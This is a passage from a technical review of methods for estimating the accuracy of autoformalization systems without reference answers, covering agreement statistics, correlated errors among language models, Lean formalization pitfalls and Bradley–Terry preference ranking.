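The agreement rate alone doesn't show which row or column of the table applies. With p = 0.6, it rises from 37% to 44% to 52% as c increases, while each agreement becomes less trustworthy. With c = 1, two systems agree on 52% of sources whether each is right 60% of the time or 40% of the time.

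The model also assumes that all sources are equally difficult. If p is instead 0.9 on half of the sources and 0.3 on the other half, with c = 0.5, average accuracy is still 0.6, and 78% of agreements are correct, close to the 82% in the table. But 99% of agreements are correct on the easy sources and only 27% on the hard ones, so a user who relies on the overall figure would trust agreements on the hard sources far too much.

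### Estimating accuracy from three systems

Under strong assumptions, the rates at which three systems agree are enough to estimate each one's accuracy. If the systems err independently and never produce the same wrong output, two of them agree only when both are right, so their agreement rate is the product of their accuracies. One pair gives one equation with two unknowns, but three systems form three pairs, which give three equations with three unknowns.

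Suppose A and B agree on 56% of sources, A and C on 48%, and B and C on 42%. Multiplying the two rates that involve A and dividing by the third leaves the square of A's accuracy:

accuracy of A = √(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = √0.64 = 0.8

The same calculation gives 0.7 for B and 0.6 for C. Nobody had to check a single output.

Suppose these rates hold for only 80% of the sources, and on the other 20% all three systems make the same error. Their true accuracies fall to 0.64, 0.56 and 0.48. But the shared errors count as agreements, so the agreement rates rise to 64.8%, 58.4% and 53.6%. The formula now gives accuracies of about 0.84, 0.77 and 0.70, which are higher than before even though the systems are less accurate.

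Collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, because the pattern of agreement would be identical if the additional 20% were very easy sources that all three systems formalized faithfully.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from agreement rates | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| True accuracy if all three share an error on the 20% | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| True accuracy if all three are right on the 20% | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

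The accuracy estimates are nearly perfect in the easy case and about 20 points too high in the other. An analyst could notice that the three systems all agree on 46.9% of sources, slightly more than the 45.0% that the estimated accuracies imply. This shows that the independence assumption is wrong, but not whether the extra agreement comes from easy sources or shared errors.

Yes-or-no answers need a small adjustment because two wrong answers always coincide. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, start from the equation

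agreement rate = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

where e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and e₁₂ is the rate at which both err. Independence means that e₁₂ = e₁e₂, and three classifiers then have an exact solution. The solution also requires each classifier to be right more than half the time, since turning every error rate e into 1 − e leaves the agreement rates unchanged. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, use the same kind of square-root formula to combine unreliable sources of labels for training data. With more than three sources, they repeat the calculation for every suitable group of three and take the mean or median.

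Platanios, Blum and Mitchell tested their method on classifiers that sort noun phrases into categories, such as whether "Monongahela" is a river. When they assumed that three classifiers erred independently, their estimates of the error rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points, and some estimates were impossible values. The designers had tried to make the classifiers' errors independent, but the rate at which two classifiers erred together differed from the rate expected under independence by an average of about eight times that expected rate.

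Their alternative allows errors to depend on one another, which leaves infinitely many solutions, so the method chooses the one closest to independence. With four classifiers, the average mistake fell to 0.5 points. In a second test, which matched brain scans to passages of a novel, it was 4.4 points with eight classifiers and 11.0 points with four. These results are good, especially for the noun phrases, but the method still assumes that solutions closer to independence are better. In the example with shared errors on 20% of sources, independent errors reproduce all three pairwise agreement rates exactly, so the method would favour the inflated estimates.

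### Dawid and Skene's method and its successors

Statisticians worked on this problem long before language models. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate the error rates of people who record information about patients when the patient's true response is unavailable. *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) describes the method as a loop:

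1. Guess the true label of each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Use the guesses to estimate how often each person gives each label when a particular label is correct.
3. Use those error rates, and how common each label is, to estimate the true labels again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

The loop improves on a simple vote because a reliable person can outweigh several unreliable ones. But if everyone makes the same error, the majority vote in step 1 selects it and step 2 counts it as correct. The method assumes conditional independence, meaning that, given the true label, one person's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely.

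Dawid and Skene's method can't be applied directly to formalizations, because it needs labels that mean the same thing for every item. An equivalence class for one theorem has no counterpart for the next, whereas "yes" can have the same meaning throughout a survey. *ExeCRE* (2026) addresses a similar problem with model-written programs, whose outputs can take any value. It reduces the outputs for each test input to two labels, without assuming that the majority output is correct, and then applies Dawid and Skene's method. The same reduction could be applied to equivalence classes, though it would treat some different errors as one.

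Medical researchers use related statistical models to evaluate diagnostic tests when no perfect test exists. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, conditional independence often fails because tests measure the same substance in the body or because they all work better on severe cases. Similarly, the models that produce formalizations may have learned from the same texts and may all do better on easy sources.

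A model that includes dependence between tests soon has more unknowns than the data can determine. Three yes-or-no tests produce eight patterns of results, whose frequencies provide seven independent numbers. The independence model already has seven unknowns: how common the disease is, and two error rates for each test. Adding terms for dependence can therefore leave no unique estimate, as Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) explain in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*. Researchers then have to add more tests or further assumptions. For example, *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) studies models that pull unknown dependence terms towards zero.

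There is still a good argument for such estimates. In the simulations in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, wrongly assuming independence biased the results but was still much better than treating an imperfect test as the gold standard. Evaluators face the same choice when expert references contain errors. However, the simulations were of medical tests, and language models may share errors more often.

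Gorbett and colleagues used Dawid and Skene's method to estimate the error rates of language models that judged whether claims were true. Two models can't share errors more often than the more accurate one errs, so if their measured rate of shared errors exceeds the lower of their estimated error rates, that estimate is too low. Across four datasets, this happened for 132 of 379 combinations of model pair and dataset (35%). On film reviews, it happened for 51 of 78 pairs. The other combinations don't show that the estimates were accurate, because an estimate can be far off without being lower than the rate of shared errors.

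Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove a more general limit. They study what language models' yes-or-no labels reveal about the share of items that are truly positive. Without restrictions on how the models' errors depend on one another, any share from 0% to 100% fits the data, because the labels could be unrelated to the truth. Assuming that positive items get at least as many "yes" labels as negative ones doesn't help, since both could still get the same number.

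A modest amount of outside information can be enough to bound accuracy. Suppose two systems agree on 60% of sources, and an expert establishes, by checking a random sample, that at least 90% of the agreed outputs are faithful. By one of Chen and colleagues' bounds, each system is then right on at least 54% of all sources. At most one system can be right on each source where they disagree, so their average accuracy can't exceed 80%. This range is wide, but it holds even if the systems' errors are correlated. The expert only has to judge existing outputs, not write references.

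### Sources with more than one acceptable reading

If a source has several acceptable readings, two outputs can disagree without either being wrong. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (2025) allows for this in its definition. Each output must be equivalent in meaning to the source, but outputs from different runs might not be equivalent to one another.

Acar and Goldweber give the example "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated." One output might require mutual TLS, a protocol in which both computers prove their identity. A second might require both mutual TLS and a signed token that authorizes payments, and a third might accept any valid credentials. The sentence alone doesn't determine which output is right. If the service handles card payments, an industry standard requires proof of authorization for payments, so proof of identity alone would not be enough.

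Ambiguity weakens the disagreement bound. If up to 20% of sources are ambiguous and two systems disagree on 40%, the ambiguous sources could account for half of the disagreements. The two error rates then add up to at least 20% instead of 40%, so their average is at least 10% instead of 20%. Even two systems that made no errors would disagree on 10% of all sources if each chose at random between two equally acceptable readings of every ambiguous source.

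Two different formalizations can also both be acceptable, depending on how they will be used. In Acar and Goldweber's API Gateway logging example, the stronger formalization rejects a stage without methods and the weaker one accepts it. A company that enforces the rule can safely use the stronger version, because every stage that passes will comply under either reading. A customer who relies on somebody else's compliance should assume only the weaker version, which holds under either reading. Neither use requires a formalization exactly equivalent to the source.

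A disagreement score doesn't show which cases the outputs disagree on. The ten API Gateway outputs had an entropy of 1.846 bits, which measures how widely they were spread over the classes. Acar and Goldweber derive a formula for the unsettled cases, which here are the stages without methods. An engineer can turn that formula into a question for whoever wrote the rule.

For 13 of the 20 cloud-configuration rules whose outputs had disagreed, the solver found no unsettled cases once the context was taken into account, so the disagreement probably came from wrong outputs and not from real ambiguity. It couldn't decide the other 7. The 13 results depend on a language model's judgements about which cases each rule allows, so they don't prove that the rules have only one meaning.

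Ambiguity can also go unnoticed when models default to the same reading. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, built 146 test items without the context and assumptions needed to judge some of the formalizations. The model Astra identified only 28.2% of the undecidable items as undecidable. A model that fails to detect missing context will probably fill it in with the usual assumptions, and two such models could agree on a reading the author never intended.

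Some systems therefore keep more than one output. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) describes a system that turns written statements about a program into checkable conditions. The system keeps both the best-scoring candidate that passes its automatic tests and the best-scoring one that fails them. The paper's stated reason is that natural language is ambiguous.

### When the checker makes mistakes

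Equivalence checkers miss many real equivalences, so a measured disagreement rate is usually too high. Chen and colleagues' bounds can correct for this if someone has measured the checker's error rates on similar pairs. For example, they could be applied to a checker that accepts 40% of pairs, recognizes at least 60% of equivalent pairs and correctly rejects at least 99% of the others.

- At most 0.40 / 0.60 = 67% of the pairs are equivalent.
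- At least (0.40 + 0.99 − 1) / 0.99 = 39% are equivalent.

The true disagreement rate is therefore between 33% and 61%. The evidence supports a minimum average error rate of only about 17%, compared with 30% if the checker's 60% rejection rate were the true disagreement rate.

Low recall weakens the evidence from agreements less than the evidence from disagreements, provided the checker misses equivalences between faithful outputs about as often as those between wrong ones. False acceptances do more harm to the evidence from agreements. If each output has a 60% chance of being faithful (p = 0.6) and two wrong outputs have a 5% chance of being equivalent (c = 0.05), both outputs are faithful in 98% of true agreements. If the checker finds 60% of equivalences and wrongly accepts 1% of other pairs, both are faithful in only 95% of the pairs it accepts.

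If the checker misses the same share of equivalences for every pair of systems, the three-system calculation lowers all the accuracy estimates by the same factor, so the ranking stays correct. For example, a checker that finds 60% of equivalences turns accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 into estimates of 0.62, 0.54 and 0.46.

The ranking can be wrong if the checker matches some systems' outputs more easily than others. Suppose B and C use the same underlying model and write in a similar style, so the checker finds 90% of the equivalences between them but only 50% of those between A and either one. The estimated accuracies become 0.42 for A, 0.66 for B and 0.57 for C. A comes last, even though it is the most accurate of the three, because it writes its formalizations differently. An evaluator can guard against this by measuring the checker's recall separately for each pair of systems.

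## When several outputs share the same error

The value of an agreement depends on how often two wrong outputs match, and the calculations above assumed a rate. Researchers have measured this rate for language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions and other tasks with short answers. Their measurements show whether models from different companies make different mistakes, but the rates don't carry over directly to formalizations, which can go wrong in many more ways.

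### How often language models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues used the recorded answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a HuggingFace leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same answer on questions that both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
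|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 60% | 33% |

Guesses match more often on Helm because each question has three wrong answers, while most HuggingFace questions have nine. Every pair on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm exceeded the guessing rate.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. These ratings have no single right answer, so Kim and colleagues measured how far each model's rating was above or below a person's. For models of average accuracy from different companies, these differences had a correlation of about 0.65, so the models tended to be too generous or too harsh about the same applicants.

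Related models shared more errors. On HuggingFace, sharing a company raised the rate of matching wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, sharing a company raised it by only 2.2 points. Pairs of more accurate models also matched more often when both were wrong, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture.

Better models can share fewer errors overall even if their errors match more often. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 20% of sources and give the same wrong output on half of those, so they share an error on 10% of sources. Two strong models might both be wrong on only 5% and give the same wrong output on 70% of those, so they share an error on 3.5%. Comparing the strong models misses fewer errors, but it catches only 30% of the cases where both are wrong, compared with 50% for the weak models.

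Different companies may offer the same model under different names. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

They also graded models against another model's answers instead of the answer key. The scores were too high for models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same company, and too low for stronger ones. We should expect the same bias when a panel of models is used as the standard.

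A model can repeat the same error in most of its reruns. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed data from 53 members of a graduate course, who asked models each question 50 times. In 77% of GPT-4.1's results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of the answers agreed. The agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement results. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was about as accurate overall but less consistent, and its high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time.

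Part of that consistency came from the multiple-choice format. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content on only 56% of questions, so the model was partly choosing by position. Formalizations have no lettered options, so this cause doesn't apply to them.

GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, but Ding found a similar pattern when testing the newer Claude Opus 4.7 on 48 of the questions. Opus 4.7's outputs reached 80% agreement on 88% of these questions, and the agreed answer was wrong on 36% of those. Models from different companies also made the same errors. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about 5 expected from the options each model tended to choose. GPT-4.1 and Opus 4.7 chose the same wrong option on 6 of the 12 questions they both got wrong, which could be chance.

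### When every model is wrong

Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 competition mathematics questions. Every model failed on the same 17 questions (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all of them would fail on only 2.1% to 2.3%.

For each of 79 GPQA Diamond questions, at least one model chose the right option. When Chen asked the same questions in free-response form, every model failed on the same 10 (12.7%). With four options and dozens of models, at least one will probably guess correctly. A model can't guess a formalization this way, so the free-response figure is probably the better guide, although it comes from few questions.

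Models can all be wrong without agreeing. A mathematical model in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) separates the two events. It assumes that each hard problem has one especially tempting wrong answer, and that a model which errs gives that answer with probability s. For M models,

P(all give the same tempting wrong answer) = P(all are wrong) × sᴹ

If three models are all wrong on 10% of sources, they share an error on 3.4% of sources when s is 0.7 and on 8.6% when s is 0.95. Comparing the three outputs cannot detect these shared errors, but it can detect the errors on the rest of the 10%.

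Some apparent shared errors are mistakes in the reference. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined 37 models' answers to a test of more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models gave the same "wrong" answer. For six of the seven, either the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. These cases were exceptional, since the models usually disagreed when they all missed a question. But if nearly every formalizer's output differs from the reference in the same way, an expert should reread the reference.

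In more interpretive tasks, it can be hard to tell whether the models or the humans are wrong. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) compared three models' diagnoses of students' difficulties in 100 items from mathematics tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus. The study attributes the gap to errors the models share. If the human consensus is sound, judging the models only by their agreement with one another would overestimate their accuracy.

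### Counting effective votes

A panel of judges that make correlated errors is less reliable than an equally large panel of independent judges. The "effective number of votes" is the number of independent judges whose average would be equally stable. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated this number for nine language models from seven companies. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators.

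The calculation uses the average correlation φ between two judges' errors. If the errors of k judges all have variance σ², their average has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The average of n independent judges has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the panel had 9/4.128 = 2.18 effective votes. Extra judges with the same correlation would add little, because n cannot exceed 1/φ, about 2.6. *RoPoLL* (2026) applies the same limit to a pool of 13 judges that score chatbot answers. The correlation between judges averaged 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third, so even a very large panel would have only about 2.0 effective votes on the first two and 1.4 on the third.

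Kohli's nine judges were 72.0% accurate by majority vote, barely above the 71.8% of the best single judge. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. The panel was unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those (9%). All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, so on the 22 where they disagreed, they must have split between the two wrong labels. Comparing their answers would have flagged those 22 items and missed the other 29.

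Some of these errors may be reasonable readings, since Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators chose the same label, the panel had 2.67 effective votes, which is higher but still far below nine.

The effective number also doesn't show how often all the models fail together. Suppose three models are each wrong on half of the sources, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. If every source has either zero or two wrong outputs, the three models never all fail. If every source has either one or three wrong outputs, they all fail on a quarter of sources. The formula gives three effective votes in both cases because the pairwise correlations are the same. Chen proves that, with three or more models, pairwise figures can't determine how often all of them fail. Researchers have to count those joint failures directly, on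 sources where they know the right answer.

### Why separate work produces joint failures

Software engineers encountered the same problem with human programmers. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately but used the same specification, and each program had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs.

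Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs. Instead, two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed at once on two of those. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the failures were independent with a test statistic of 100.51, where 2.33 would have been enough for 99% confidence.

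Students at different universities made the same mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different answer when the computer rounds numbers. Others tested whether three points lie on a line by checking only for an angle of 0 degrees, although 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification, which they had revised after problems in an earlier experiment.

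The same misunderstanding sometimes produced different behaviour. Forgetting the 180-degree case made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the programs used different algorithms. The first program also failed on all 37 inputs where the second did. On the other 194, only the first failed, so comparing the two could have exposed the fault.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why joint failures occur even when nobody copies. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose program would fail on it. Later work, such as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, calls this variation in "difficulty". Two programmers chosen separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

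P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Independence predicts a joint failure rate equal to the squared average. The variance is zero only if all inputs that occur in use are equally difficult. Otherwise, joint failures are more common than independence predicts.

For example, suppose formalizers get 5% of outputs wrong on the easiest 90% of sources and 75% wrong on the hardest 10%. The average error rate is 12%, so independence predicts that two formalizers will both be wrong on 1.4% of sources. The true figure is 5.9%, and nearly all of those cases are hard sources. A majority vote of three would fail on 9.1% of sources, compared with 4.0% under independence. On the hard sources voting makes things worse, raising the error rate from 75% to 84%. (These figures assume that wrong outputs always match, so they are the worst case for voting.)

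Difficulty probably doesn't fully explain why language models share errors. Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar degree, which preserved differences in difficulty but removed any other connection between the judges. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. Some items may be hard for models in ways that human disagreement doesn't show, but the models also seem to share mistakes that people don't make.

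Testing can increase the proportion of remaining errors that are shared. About half of the faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment involved two or more programs, and they suggest as one possible explanation that compilers and tests remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. Type-checking could have the same effect on formalizations. It rejects an invented library name, which may appear in only one output, but accepts a misreading that several outputs share.

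Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and the original specification. Of a million inputs, 429 made two or more of the 48 programs fail, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. They traced many of these failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting was still worthwhile, since a single program failed on an average of 387 inputs and a majority vote of three programs failed on 131.

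The gain was smaller in a study with more varied tasks. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues combined five model-written programs for each of 224 problems. Voting raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, that share was below 30%. The researchers also inspected the code by hand and found that programs with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying fault.

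### Errors that formalizers are likely to share

Some formalization errors come from the formal language and its library, so they can affect any model that follows the source's notation. In Lean, every operation must return a value, even where ordinary mathematics leaves the result undefined. The four statements below are well formed and look like direct translations.

| Source | Lean statement | Meaning in Lean |
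|---|---|---|
| For natural numbers a and b, a − b = 0 only if a = b | `∀ a b : ℕ, a - b = 0 → a = b` | False: subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 1 − 2 = 0 |
| 2/3 × 6 = 4 | `2 / 3 * 6 = 4` | False: Lean treats the numbers as natural numbers and rounds 2/3 down to 0 |
| No real number x satisfies 1/x = 0 | `∀ x : ℝ, 1 / x ≠ 0` | False: Mathlib defines 1/0 as 0, so x = 0 is a counterexample |
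| 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − … = ln 2 | `∑' n : ℕ, (-1 : ℝ) ^ n / (n + 1) = Real.log 2` | False: the sum is 0 in Mathlib |

The last example depends on a library definition. Mathlib's standard infinite sum, `∑'`, covers only series whose terms can be added in any order, and it returns 0 for all others. The series for ln 2 converges only if its terms stay in order. So a calculus textbook and Mathlib give different meanings to what looks like the same expression.

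If two models make the same literal translation, an equivalence checker will correctly report that they agree. One output that uses integers in the first example, or real numbers in the second, would reveal the error. Because all four statements are false, a prover might also find a counterexample.

Dropped conclusions and added hypotheses are harder to notice because the resulting statement is usually still true. Meek, Ge and colleagues (*Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, 2026) found many such changes in a library written by AI agents. The agents worked through a textbook on numerical methods for differential equations, a subject mostly absent from Mathlib, and completed proofs for 84 of the book's 175 statements. A language model then compared the Lean statements with the book. Two of the researchers checked 20 of its verdicts and agreed with all ten acceptances and eight of the ten rejections.

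Among those eight, the most common problem was that the Lean version covered only part of the original. One definition in the book introduces three quantities, but the Lean version defines only one. Several theorems and definitions had extra assumptions in Lean, such as a limit on the size of a matrix. A theorem about matrices of every size became seven theorems covering only sizes 1 to 7.

Separate systems could easily make the same changes, since a general theorem that is hard for one agent to prove is probably hard for another. Meek and colleagues can't show how often this happens, because they audited only one formalization of each book.

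Their audit of ReasBook, another AI-written library, had less independent evidence. ReasBook contains only Lean code, so for 1,834 of its 1,864 entries the judge had to compare the Lean statement with a description that the same AI system had written. If the system misread the textbook, both would probably contain the same error. Meek and colleagues call this part of their audit "largely a self-consistency check".

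Models can also learn the same mistake from published formalizations. If two models were trained on the ProofNet entry with the missing minus sign, both might reproduce the error. Their outputs would then agree with each other and with the reference, although all three would be wrong. Models from different companies can still share the error if their training data includes the same public benchmark.

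A misleading source creates a different problem, because it may be unclear which output is faithful. Suppose a misprinted exercise asks for a proof that x² ≥ x for every real number x. This is false for x = 1/2 but true for every integer. A literal formalization is faithful and can't be proved. If several models silently replace "real number" with "integer", their outputs will agree and be provable, but they will no longer match the source. The models may have guessed the writer's intent correctly, but only the writer or the original context can confirm that.

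The benchmark audits described earlier show that such errors are common even in work by experts. But the audits count faulty references and don't measure how often two formalizers make the same mistake on the same source.

A few studies of formalization come close to measuring shared errors. Wang and colleagues counted specifications that copied a program's fault, but that is agreement between a model and a program, not between two models. The number of shared errors can't be determined from Feng and colleagues' figures. For 10 of the rules in Acar and Goldweber's larger study, every output was too weak, but the outputs still differed from one another. The study left out the 24 rules on which all the outputs agreed, which is where any error common to every output would be.

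Measuring directly how often wrong formalizations coincide would require expert verdicts on several outputs for each source, followed by an equivalence test on the wrong ones. ProofNetVerif already has much of the necessary data. Reviewers originally labelled about 2,600 of its outputs as wrong, and these cover at most 371 exercises, so many exercises must have several wrong outputs. Sorting each exercise's wrong outputs into equivalence classes would give an estimate, at least for the older models in the collection.

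### Whether different model families help

Using models from different companies is the obvious way to avoid shared errors. For their audit, Meek and colleagues chose a second judge from another model family "to avoid correlated blind spots". Available measurements suggest a small benefit. The table gives the average correlation between two models' errors.

| Study and task | Same family | Different families |
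|---|---|---|
| Kohli, relations between sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, a mixture of easier benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder multiple-choice questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims (first method) | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims (second method) | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Model family also doesn't reliably predict which pairs of judges will be correlated. Each of the three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel combined judges from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best judges tended to fail on the same hard items, and when Kohli kept only the most accurate judge from each of the seven companies, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93.

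A lower correlation doesn't necessarily mean many fewer shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues divide the rate at which two models accept the same false claim into two parts:

shared error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Changing model families mainly affects the second part. If both models are wrong 20% of the time, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% with ρ still at 0.36 would reduce them to 6.8%.

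Gorbett and colleagues used probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to decide whether each model treated a claim as true. With the first kind of probe, pairs of models from the same family shared errors on 9.8% of false claims, and pairs from different families on 8.9%. With the second kind, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so it would be better to test a particular pair on labelled examples than to judge it by which companies made the models.

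The evidence is stronger for using different models instead of rerunning one. In one of Chen's tests, repeated answers from the best model had an error correlation of 0.80, while answers from different models of similar accuracy had a correlation of 0.42. Three answers therefore amount to about 1.2 effective votes when they come from the same model and 1.6 when they come from different models. The mixed group was also more accurate by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Nogueira and colleagues also found that voting helped least when all the programs came from one model.

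This works only if the models are similarly accurate. Chen also formed all 455 groups of three from 15 models of mixed ability. On average, a majority vote was 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best model on the harder questions and 2 points less accurate on the easier ones, because two weak models could outvote a strong one. If an evaluator uses comparison only to flag outputs for review, a weak model is less harmful, but it still creates many disagreements that give no information about the stronger model's output.

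None of these experiments tested formalizations, where changing the model may help less with some errors than with others. A second model is unlikely to repeat an accidental slip, such as a missing minus sign that neither model has seen in training. It is much more likely to repeat an error that comes from the wording of the source, a supplied list of variables or a Mathlib definition, because it works with the same material. Finding those errors requires evidence from outside the outputs, such as a concrete test case with a known answer.

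## Asking a judge which of two formalizations is better

In a preference comparison, a person or a language model judges which of two outputs is more faithful to the source. Unlike an equivalence checker, this judge reads the source. An evaluator can combine many such judgments to rank several outputs for one source or several systems across many sources.

### Turning preferences into a ranking

The simplest ranking counts how often each system wins, which is unfair if some systems faced stronger opponents. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, corrects for this. It gives each system i a positive strength π_i and assumes that

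P(judge prefers i to j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

A system with a strength of 3 should therefore beat one with a strength of 1 in three-quarters of their comparisons.

Suppose a judge compares four systems, using 20 sources for each of three pairs.

| Pair | Wins for the first | Wins for the second |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12 | 8 |
| B and C | 12 | 8 |
| C and D | 18 | 2 |

C has the best record, with 26 wins out of 40 (65%), followed by A with 60% and B with 50%. But 18 of C's wins came against D, the weakest system. We fit the model by setting D's strength to 1. C beat D nine times as often as it lost, so C's strength is 9. B beat C 1.5 times as often as it lost, so B's strength is 1.5 × 9 = 13.5. A beat B by the same ratio, so A's strength is 20.25. The ranking by strength is A, B, C, D. The model predicts that A would beat C in 69% of comparisons, although the judge never compared them.

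*OpenDeepThink* (2026) describes a system in which a model judge compares candidate solutions to a problem. Each candidate is compared with only four randomly chosen others, so raw win rates would depend on which others were chosen. The system therefore uses Bradley–Terry.

The strengths fit this example exactly because the compared pairs don't form a loop. When they do, the ratios usually conflict, and a program looks for the strengths that make the observed results most likely. A common method starts with equal strengths and repeatedly replaces each one using

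new π_i = (wins of i) / Σⱼ [n_ij / (π_i + π_j)]

where n_ij is the number of comparisons between i and j. Once the strengths settle, each system's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

### Ties, order effects and cycles

The basic model does not allow for ties, which are common with formalizations because two correct outputs may differ only in variable names. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) counts a tie as half a win for each side. The alternative is to drop ties, which can greatly change the estimated gap. If A and B tie on 90 sources and A wins 8 of the other 10, A's estimated strength is about 1.1 times B's when ties count as half-wins and four times B's when they are dropped.

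Judges can also favour an answer because of where it appears. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini usually preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be chance. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), this order effect is strongest when the candidates are close in quality. This matters for formalizations, which may differ by a single symbol. Human choices may also need a correction for position. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks models by users' choices between data analyses, includes one.

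Randomizing the order stops one system from always getting the better position, but it leaves the individual verdicts unreliable. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026) describes judging every pair in both orders and recording a tie if the verdicts conflict. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, instead estimate the order effect for each judge. They work with the logarithm of strength, s = ln π, and add a term b for the judge's preference for the first position:

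ln(p / (1 − p)) = s_i − s_j + b if i comes first, or s_i − s_j − b if i comes second

Here p is the probability that the judge prefers i. Suppose i is better by 1 on this scale and the judge has a strong order effect of b = 2. The judge then prefers i 95% of the time when it comes first and 27% of the time when it comes second, an average of 61%. Without the order effect, it would prefer i 73% of the time. Averaging the two orders therefore picks the right winner but makes the gap look too small. Counting conflicting verdicts as half-wins has the same effect. The shrinkage varies with the size of the gap, so one set of strengths generally can't fit all the averaged results. Cai and colleagues' method avoids this problem and doesn't require judging every pair in both orders.

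Fitted strengths cannot represent a cycle, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In the four-system example, suppose the judge now compares A with C on 20 sources and prefers C on 12. The fitted strengths become 9 each for A, B and C, and 1 for D. The model ranks the top three as tied and predicts an even split between any two of them, although each of those pairs split 12 to 8.

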